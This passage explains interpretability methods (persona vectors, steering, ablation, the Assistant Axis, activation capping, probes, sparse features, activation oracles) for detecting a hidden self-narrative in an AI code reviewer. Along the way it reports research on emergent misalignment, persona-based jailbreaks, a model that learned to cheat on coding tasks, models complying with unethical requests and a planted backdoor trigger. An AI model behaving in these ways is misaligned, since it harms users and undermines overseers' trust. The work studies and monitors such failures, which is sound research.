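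**Timing.** The timing of steering can also matter. Yap's autonomy direction made the agent act on its own much more often when it was applied while the model read the prompt, but had no detectable effect when applied only during the answer. Izawa and colleagues did change traits by steering only the answer, so Yap's result may depend on the model's unusual architecture or on the behaviour being steered. But if a model reviewing code determines its verdict while reading the code, steering only its answer may be too late to change that verdict.

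Random vectors used for comparison should have the same norm as the persona vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both random and shuffled controls. Shuffling usually means randomly assigning the answers to the two groups before computing the vector. This is a stricter control than a random direction because the resulting vector still reflects how the model's activations normally vary.

**Fluency and accuracy.** A model that can no longer write properly may stop approving code for reasons unrelated to deference. Izawa and colleagues found that steering could make text incoherent while MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. Multiple-choice answers are so short that the model has little opportunity to become incoherent. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), which steered models with sparse features, found a moderate correlation of about 0.30 between an answer's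 coherence and its accuracy. The code reviewer therefore needs separate checks of whether its reviews make sense and whether it still finds the bugs.

**Unrelated traits.** Even a fluent and accurate model may have changed in other ways. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, with and without preventative steering. They measured how often each model hallucinated and how often it complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench safety test.

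| Model | Complied with harmful requests, no steering | Complied with harmful requests, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination, which it was supposed to control. Coherence stayed about the same and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of strengths, so neither measure would have revealed the change. Each result comes from a single training run, but the effect on refusals was large in all three models. The side effect made these models safer, but in a study of leaks it could be mistaken for the predicted change. For instance, a vector that made a model refuse more requests of every kind would also make it block more code.

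Results also depend on which behaviour researchers score. When Sun and Zhang steered Qwen towards forgiveness, a judge model rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving, but Qwen's choices in several games became less forgiving. In one game about trusting a partner who had betrayed it, Qwen wrote about "rebuilding confidence" but sent only about $30. This is another reason to score the code review by its verdict.

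### What successful steering proves

If the steered model blocks the change and all the controls come out as they should, this shows that steering along the direction can change the verdict. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

Steering also can't establish that a particular vector is the correct one. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show this with linear algebra. Adding a small multiple α*v* of a steering vector *v* to the activation changes the output by approximately α*Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each number in the activation. If *J* maps some nonzero vector *n* to zero, then *v* and *v* + *n* have approximately the same effect on the output.

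In the three-number example, suppose that later layers ignore the third number. The vectors *v* = (2, 1, −2) and *w* = (2, 1, 2) then steer the model identically. But on the review, the current model looks more deferential than the reference when scored with *v* (2 versus 0) and less deferential when scored with *w* (about 3.3 versus 4). A vector can therefore steer the model successfully even if its projections don't measure the trait it is named after.

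The experiments that accompany this argument are less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length one to their steering vectors and found little difference, but this is a weak test if the steering vectors are much longer than one. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) yet had similar effects. This could be because many directions work equally well, or because neither vector had much effect at the strength tested.

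### Removing a direction

Ablation is a better test of whether the model uses a direction. It removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, where *u* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

For the review with a projection of 2, ablation has the same result as steering with α = −2/3, since both reduce the projection to 0. But if the projection at another token is −1, the same steering takes it to −3, while ablation takes it to 0. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, which preserves any information in the differences between them, whereas ablation makes all the projections equal, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell cases apart. Ablation leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along the direction.

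*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a well-controlled example. It studied a response pattern called "derailing" and removed the associated direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore a direction removed only at an earlier one. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9. A repeat of the experiment with a direction fitted to the other half of the data reduced it from 23 to 5. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Removing a random direction changed the text of 42 answers in the first run and 44 in the second but preserved the derailing behaviour. A random intervention that left every answer unchanged would have been a weaker control, because it could not have affected derailing.

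Ablation often removes only part of a behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a misalignment direction from a Qwen2.5 model that had become broadly misaligned through training on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. The model was evidently using the direction, but something else accounted for the remaining misaligned answers. A failed ablation is therefore hard to interpret, since other directions may carry the same information.

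The results also depend on whether the intervention happens during or after training. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice increased later misalignment from about 24% to 50%. The model may have had to learn more of the trait to offset the steering, which would be the reverse of preventative steering. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) instead removed a small set of persona directions throughout training, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model trained without the persona directions also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have had little bad behaviour to generalise from.

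For the code reviewer, researchers should ablate the deference direction only after training, while the model does ordinary reviews. They should also try setting the projection to the reference model's average, because zero isn't necessarily a normal value for the network. Activation capping is gentler still, since it changes an activation only when the projection passes a limit. If the model blocks the buggy change after any of these interventions and still finds the same bugs, this is good evidence that something along that direction normally contributes to its timid verdicts.

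### Whether the vector describes the model

Even then, it might not be a self-narrative, because the deference vector captures whatever distinguished the deferential answers from the assertive ones, which may include apologies, hedging and favourite subjects.

A persona vector may also pick up the instruction used to elicit the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that projections rose linearly with the level of a trait written into the system prompt and took this as a validation of the vectors. But a vector that measured what the model had been told to do should give the same result. Both prompts in a pair give an instruction, so the effect of simply being instructed should cancel out, but one prompt may ask for something unusual and the other for what the model does anyway. In Sun and Zhang's games, instructions to be selfish produced about the same projections as no instruction. Their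 altruism vector may therefore partly measure how far the model has departed from its default behaviour.

Persona vectors may also mainly change tone. Izawa and colleagues traced much of the vectors' effect to three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in each of their two models. They call these "style modulation heads" because steering them changes style with little effect on facts or on following instructions. One of the six traits they tested was "loser", or chronic helplessness, which is close to the timid reviewer. If deference works the same way, its vector might mainly control how timid a review sounds.

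Nadaf offers some evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. The model read the same answer after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, so differences in the answer's tone couldn't affect the result. About 82% of the resulting persona directions lay outside a comparable set of style directions. But the system prompts differed, so the activations might reflect the words "reckless" and "cautious" rather than traits the model attributes to the speaker. Applying the descriptions to an uninvolved third party would test this.

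Good evidence also suggests that trait vectors aren't specific to the Assistant. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from them using passages about a character called Alex, who, for example, "operates with intent to cause harm". These vectors still steered the finished chat model. Some came from so early in pre-training that the model had not yet learned to be an assistant, so the direction for evil can't have begun as part of the Assistant's account of itself.

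*Where is the Mind?* (2026) draws a related conclusion from work by Gilg and colleagues, who studied a direction that corresponds to how much a model likes a task. In the default Assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil persona, the same direction became strongly active for phishing. The direction therefore seems to track the preferences of whichever character is speaking.

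A supporter of the persona selection model could accept all of this. If the Assistant is one character among many, its traits should use the same directions as other characters' traits, and its projections onto those directions during ordinary work would show how it compares with those characters. That seems reasonable, but the projections would establish only that the Assistant is deferential, not that it has an account of itself as a junior employee.

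The vectors can also miss differences that matter for behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on two datasets for each of 12 false facts, one generated from instructions to assert the fact and the other from a description of a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it tended to state the falsehood while still believing the truth. Yet the two datasets had similar projections on all eight persona vectors. The projections indicated that the data was false, but not whether the model would come to believe it or only state it, which is closer to what a study of self-narratives needs to measure.

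One possible improvement is to build the vector from a contrast in who has the trait. Sun and Zhang extracted separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for its expectation that others would be altruistic, and found that they were partly distinct. Researchers could likewise extract one vector from "You are a junior developer" and another from "The person who booked this meeting room is a junior developer", each with a matching prompt about a senior developer. They could then remove the part that the two have in common:

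*v*<sub>self</sub>′ = *v*<sub>self</sub> − (*v*<sub>self</sub>·*u*<sub>other</sub>)*u*<sub>other</sub>

where *u*<sub>other</sub> is the second vector scaled to length one. What remains should depend less on the word "junior" and more on whom it describes, although it could still reflect an instruction to play a role. If ablating it during ordinary reviews made the model as strict with the chief engineer as it is with an intern, without making it stricter with interns, general caution would be an unlikely explanation.

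## Measuring distance from the default character with the Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures a trait that researchers chose in advance, such as deference. Lu and colleagues instead started with hundreds of characters and looked for the directions along which they differ most. The main direction runs roughly from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the Assistant close to the professional end. Researchers can use a closely related direction, the Assistant Axis, to measure how far a model is from its default character while it works on an unrelated task.

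### Mapping the characters

Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and had the models answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly (while still calling itself an AI) or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that expressed the role to get a vector for each character.

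The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main differences between these vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Bards and ghosts were at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine.

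The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

*v* = *a*<sub>Assistant</sub> − (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>Assistant</sub> is the average activation when the model answers the questions as itself, and the *r*<sub>*i*</sub> are the vectors of the *N* roles it fully adopted. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages for other models, because their first components might represent something else.

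Steering along the axis changed what the models said when asked who they were. When Qwen had a system prompt describing it as a debugger and was asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Evidence from before post-training

Two experiments suggest that the axis existed before the model was trained to be the Assistant. In the first, the researchers ran answers written by Gemma's chat version through its base version and repeated their analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Some of this similarity is expected because both models processed the same words, but the base model already separated these characters in much the same way.

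The second experiment is better evidence that the direction is meaningful in a base model. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis probably first distinguished kinds of human characters and later became associated with being an AI. A high projection could therefore mean that the model is writing like a consultant, whether or not it represents itself as one.

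### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its default character during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and gave the model under study no system prompt. For each turn, they projected that model's average activation onto the axis.

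All three models drifted only slightly from the Assistant end during coding and writing, but moved much further away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, so it isn't specific to one simulated user. Real users may still behave differently from the simulated ones.

As with persona vectors, some of the shift may come from the words themselves, since a comforting reply uses different words from a bug fix. An experiment could control for this by having the model read the same code review after a therapy-like conversation and after a coding conversation.

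Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. A model that has drifted may therefore return to its default as soon as the user asks for ordinary help. This happened in one conversation where the user had told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. After several requests for practical explanations, Qwen's activations returned to the normal range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests.

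### Testing an unrelated task after a personal conversation

If coding keeps a model near its default character, a study that uses only fresh coding tasks will rarely observe the model anywhere else. A null result on such uncued tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model stays near that character in other settings. A stronger test is to hold a long personal conversation with the model first and then give it an unrelated task.

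For the code reviewer, researchers could have one of three conversations of equal length come before the review of the payment system. In the first, the user talks about a painful divorce. In the second, the user asks for help with unrelated code. In the third, the user asks for a summary of a transcript of someone else's divorce counselling, which controls for the emotional vocabulary. Divorce is a better topic than machine consciousness, which would put claims about the model into the context. The user should also say that a colleague wrote the payment code, because the model might reasonably be gentle about a distressed person's own work.

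If the review becomes more timid only after the personal conversation, the drift may have carried over. Measuring the projection at the start of the review would help confirm this. If the projection is back to normal but the review is still timid, distance from the Assistant is an unlikely cause. Even a clear carry-over wouldn't show that the model learned a self-narrative in training, since the conversation could have created one.

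Coding doesn't always keep a model's manner stable. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly software work, between people and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. After filler, Claude typically said it had no favourite programming language, but after a real session it might choose Python.

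In one session tested on 23 models, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The size of the shift is uncertain because judge models disagreed about it across the full set of sessions. These questions also asked the models about themselves, but Ding and colleagues tested a task that didn't, asking for a single shell command and nothing else. After the real session, the four Claude models in the test broke this format more often, and several other models wrote much longer answers.

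This could be a leak, or the models may have been continuing the style of the session. Reminding a model that it was an AI assistant and showing it an example of the right format brought back the short answers. On other strict formats, though, the reminder worked no better than a similar exchange that didn't mention identity, which favours the stylistic explanation. Ding and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four new programming tasks after part of the session and found no consistent effect, but with three trials per condition they could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

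### Activation capping

If drift causes a change in behaviour, preventing the drift should prevent the change. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which works as follows:

1. Compute the Assistant Axis at each layer and scale it to length one.
2. Choose a minimum projection τ. They set it near the average for the default Assistant.
3. At every token, calculate the projection *h*·*v* of the current activation.
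4. If the projection is below τ, add just enough of *v* to raise it to τ. Otherwise leave the activation alone.
5. Do this at several neighbouring layers at once, because capping one layer has little effect.

As a formula, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

With τ = 3, capping adds 2*v* to an activation whose projection is 1 and leaves one whose projection is 5 unchanged. The best settings capped activations at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

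Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, for example by telling the model it is an experienced hacker. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% (a summary by Anthropic gives roughly 50%) without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same prompts and tests, so the results might be somewhat worse on new ones. In separate conversations, capping stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions and led Llama to treat suicidal remarks as a sign of distress.

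In a study of leaks, capping can help show whether a behaviour depends on leaving the default character. If the review is timid only after the personal conversation, and capping makes it firm again, drift probably contributed to the timidity. But capping can't remove a self-narrative that belongs to the default character. If the Assistant's implicit self-narrative is that it is a junior employee, holding the model near the Assistant would preserve the timidity. Capping may also affect ordinary work, because a minimum near the Assistant's average would raise many normal activations.

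### The Assistant as a reference for other voices

The axis measures distance from the Assistant from the outside. Two related studies suggest that the model itself uses the Assistant as a point of comparison when it reads text. Both measure the model's uncertainty about the next token with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over every possible next token and *p* is its probability. Entropy is the average surprise the model should expect from the next token. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06.

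In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. This held when all five wrote and read as pirates, but Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default Assistant. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference.

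The models responded to their own writing without being asked who wrote it, so the response requires no self-reflection. It may not require much self-representation either. A model's own text consists of words to which it assigned high probability, and G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal record of how surprising the latest token was. The models might therefore be responding to predictable text without representing it as their own. When G. and Lindsey asked models whether someone had inserted text into their answer, the models could often tell, but they used a different mechanism. Asking a model about authorship may thus miss the process that operates during ordinary reading.

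The June 2026 follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), did test whether a model identifies text as its own. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Then, under each persona and with no persona, it judged whether it had written the summaries. With no persona, it put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 89%, and the pirate's at 5%.

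Let *H*<sub>*e*</sub>(*g*) be the average entropy when the model reads persona *g*'s text as persona *e*. With no persona prompt, the model was less likely to claim a text when *H*<sub>Assistant</sub>(*g*) − *H*<sub>*g*</sub>(*g*) was large (*r* = −0.81), meaning that the text was much less predictable to the Assistant than to its author. One might expect a pirate to compare itself with the author in the same way, but that comparison didn't predict the judgements of distinctive personas. A better predictor was

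*H*<sub>Assistant</sub>(*g*) − *H*<sub>*e*</sub>(*g*)

The pirate tended to claim authorship of a text if it was more predictable to the pirate than to the Assistant, regardless of who wrote it.

G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 references. No substitute was as consistently good. For readers that resemble the Assistant, such as the librarian, the Assistant was one of the worst references, and the base model wasn't a good one either.

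G. suggests that the model may be comparing two hypotheses, that the current persona wrote the text or that the Assistant did, but calls this speculative. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. "The Assistant" here means the model without a persona prompt, so the reference might be a character or just the network's usual output. One could test which it is by training the model to have a different default voice and checking whether the pirate persona's judgements change to match.

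If G. is right, the default character remains available to the model even while it plays someone else. This is another reason to doubt that asking the code reviewer to write as a blunt senior architect would remove its usual self-narrative. But the comparison depends on how predictable a text is, which is a matter of voice, so it could distinguish the Assistant from a pirate even if the model had no account of the Assistant's rank or history.

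### What a position on the axis leaves out

A projection is a single number, so it doesn't measure differences at right angles to the axis. Suppose the axis is the first coordinate of a two-dimensional space and seniority is the second. A junior developer at (8, −3) and a principal engineer at (8, 3) both have a projection of 8. This is a realistic problem for the code reviewer, because both roles are ordinary professionals and would probably lie near the Assistant end. In Lu and colleagues' map, the amateur was among the most extreme roles on the second component in all three models, and the axis isn't designed to measure that component.

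Similarly, when the researchers steered Llama away from the Assistant, it described itself as a human about as often as it invented a nonhuman identity. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but Llama was more willing to answer harmful questions as the demon.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) test more directly whether the axis captures the content of what a model has learned. They trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. All four copies moved away from the Assistant end, and the one taught that users are exploitative moved furthest. It read bad intent into 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Yet capping left the models' beliefs about users unchanged and barely affected how much money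 they sent to strangers in a trust game. The study tested beliefs about other people, but a model's beliefs about itself could survive capping just as easily.

Restoring the projection doesn't always restore the default manner, either. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back towards the Assistant after a coding session, its answers became slightly less assistant-like. They tried only one layer and didn't check whether steering had made the text less fluent, so this is weak evidence that the axis doesn't cause the behaviour.

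The axis also depends on how researchers construct it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared similar Assistant vectors with their English counterpart and found a cosine similarity of 0.92 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.71 for those with little. A low projection in a less common language may therefore mean only that the English axis fits that language badly. *Many Are My Names* uses a similar contrast between the Assistant and role-play, but treats it as a measuring scale rather than the one true Assistant direction. Lu and colleagues add that the Assistant may not correspond to a straight line in activation space, and that some of its character may be in the weights without appearing in the activations.

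For the code reviewer, the axis is therefore most useful when combined with a more specific contrast. Researchers could extract vectors for a junior developer and a principal engineer, then project the model's activations during the review onto the difference between them. The Assistant Axis would show whether the model was still near its default character, and the second projection would show which role its activations resembled more.

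## Probes, sparse features and decoders that turn activations into text

The comparison between a junior developer and a principal engineer still depends on researchers choosing the right pair of roles, and on the difference in average activations being enough to tell them apart. A probe replaces the averages with a trained classifier. Other methods don't require anyone to name a role or trait in advance, so they could reveal a self-narrative nobody had thought of, but their results are harder to check.

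### How to train a probe for a self-narrative

A linear probe takes an activation *h* and estimates the probability *p* that some property is present:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

over labelled examples, where *y* is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Like a persona vector, *w* is a direction. But training can favour a small, consistent difference between the groups over a large one that varies a lot.

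For the code reviewer, the probe should detect whether the model represents itself as a junior employee during an ordinary review. Researchers can't label ordinary reviews for this, because it is what they want to find out. They have to train the probe on texts where the narrative is explicit, such as conversations in which the assistant mentions that it joined the team last month, and then apply it to uncued tasks. Several checks are needed along the way:

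- Hold out topics and wording. If the training conversations are about websites and use phrases like "I'm new here", the test conversations should be about something else and use other phrases.
- Train a second probe on shuffled labels and compare the two on new texts. With 4,096 numbers per activation, some probe can almost always separate 60 training texts perfectly, however the researchers label them.
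- Vary the ranks of the assistant, the user and the code's author independently, which gives eight combinations. The probe's output should change only with the assistant's rank.
- Apply the probe to a junior clerk's lines in a novel. If it responds just as strongly, it tracks any speaker, as the emotion directions of Sofroniew and colleagues did.

### A probe that has learned only the topic

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 3 if the conversation is about fixing a bug and −3 if it is about designing a system. The second is 1 if the assistant is junior and −1 if it is senior. In the training conversations, every junior assistant fixes a bug, giving (3, 1), and every senior one designs a system, giving (−3, −1).

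Training will give the first number three times the weight of the second, for example *w* = (3, 1) with *b* = 0. For a junior assistant, *w*·*h* = 10 and *p* is almost 1. The probe will score 100% on new conversations of the same kind. It will also beat a probe trained on shuffled labels, which would score about 50%.

Now a senior assistant fixes a bug. The activation is (3, −1), so *w*·*h* = 8, and the probe gives a 99.97% probability that the assistant is junior. For a junior assistant designing a system, it gives a 0.03% probability of junior. The probe's accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. It would classify almost any model reviewing the payment bug as junior, because it has learned to detect bug fixes.

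Training on all four combinations solves the problem in this example because the topic no longer predicts the label, so its weight falls to zero. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers can't balance every confound, so they still need to test the probe on topics that were not in its training data.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also miss a signal that controls the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. After three particular Latin words, the model switches from English to French 98.9% of the time.

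The researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish French from English. The probes classified natural French text correctly at every layer. But when English text ended with the trigger, the probes at layers 17 to 26 classified the activations as English, even though the model was about to write French.

To find out whether the signal was still there, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model with the trigger and saved its activations, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but inserted one saved activation. They measured the model's preference for French by *D*, the average score it gave to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones:

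recovery = (*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>noise</sub>) / (*D*<sub>trigger</sub> − *D*<sub>noise</sub>)

If *D* is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a patched value of 2.3 is a 50% recovery. By about layer 7, inserting the activation at the prompt's last token was enough to restore the preference for French. Corrupting that activation at any single layer eliminated the effect. The information was therefore present in activations that the probes classified as English.

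Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. This is less certain, because they found no stable French direction at layers 16 to 29 to compare it with. They also studied only one model and trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. The probes may have been correct in a sense, since the text so far was in English. The activations could have recorded that the trigger had appeared, and the last layer, which accounted for about 62% of the effect, could have converted this into French.

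A probe could miss a self-narrative in the same way. A probe trained on phrases like "I'm new here" detects whatever the model represents when an assistant describes itself as junior. Post-training might have produced something that affects verdicts in the same way but is represented differently in the activations. A null result is therefore more informative if the probe has already detected a planted junior-employee narrative in another model's ordinary reviews.

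### Sparse features and the "toxic persona"

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features without labelled examples. It approximates each activation as

*h* ≈ *c* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *c* is a constant vector, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how active that feature is. Training minimises the error of this approximation while keeping nearly all the *f*<sub>*i*</sub> at zero for any one token. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

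Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice or insecure code. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They used pre-training text for this, because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pre-training. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

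1. Record the average activation of every feature on 44 prompts, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each feature, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten.

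The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was number 10 in the ranking. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text and on jailbreaks in chat logs, particularly those that have the model adopt a persona. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other features in the ranking were related to sarcasm.

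The toxic persona feature also worked as a warning sign. In the main set of fine-tuned models, the rise in its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, its activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the test. It isn't clear whether the models with 5% bad examples had a real problem too rare for the test to catch or only a harmless trace of the bad data, a difference that matters when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

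This is good evidence that a feature for a type of character can control behaviour on unrelated questions, but weaker evidence of a self-narrative, because the feature also responds to villains in other people's writing. After training that rewarded bad advice, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes described themselves in their reasoning as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original often mentioned that it was ChatGPT. But the feature analysis was on GPT-4o, so nobody has shown that the feature produces these descriptions.

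A single toxic character also doesn't explain everything the models did. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code gave answers close to the top of the rating scale, which the original models did not do when they played toxic characters. It attributes this to training damaging the model's general ability to represent personas.

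OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at features that became less active. An "assistant persona" feature fell most, and amplifying it reduced misalignment to below 1%. This feature seems closer to an account of what the model is, but the study also labels it "explanatory content", so it may represent a kind of writing more than a kind of speaker.

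Researchers could use the same procedure on the code reviewer by comparing it with a checkpoint from before post-training, but they would need to separate the effect of the narrative from the effect of training on code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does this by subtracting the changes that come from the subject of the training data alone.

Researchers looking for a latent self-narrative would also have no known behaviour to search for. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, a list short enough to read. But they point out that their case was easy, since the training was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was obvious. Full post-training changes far more, and a faint self-narrative of being junior would be much less conspicuous than a toxic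 persona.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Even without a sparse autoencoder, the difference between two models' activations can reveal what one of them learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a model and its fine-tuned copy the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference for each of the first five tokens:

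δ<sub>*j*</sub> = average of (*h*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>fine-tuned</sup> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>original</sup>)

They used these differences to produce lists of related words and to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with a baking manual.

The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. For more specific details, the figures were 30% with the differences and 1% without them.

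The method works poorly in the cases where it would be most useful. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model left minimal or no detectable traces. Mixing unrelated text into narrow training data also removed most of the trace, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents generally identified the subject at most. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Because every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its errors by always representing baking a little.

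This also limits what a positive result would mean. If the words for the code reviewer included "junior" and "intern", the model would have been representing junior staff while processing random web pages, where the Assistant isn't speaking. That would show the concept was always slightly active, but not that the model applied it to itself. To test whether the model applies the concept to itself, researchers could compute the difference separately for the Assistant's turns and the user's turns in ordinary conversations.

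### Decoders that answer questions

A decoder is a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to answer questions about the original model's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer, the researchers add an activation *v* from the model under study to the activation *h* at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

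*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖*v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the activations. They were then tested on fine-tuned models that were not used in training.

| What the oracle had to report | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
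| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
| Facts about fictional people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained decoder |

The last test is the most relevant to self-narratives. The researchers trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, prompted them with only "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. These details were in the fine-tuned model's weights but not in the prompt. They weren't in the oracle's weights either, because it was made from a copy without that training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%. Decoders can therefore recover parts of a stored biography, though not reliably, and in this test the prompt named the character.

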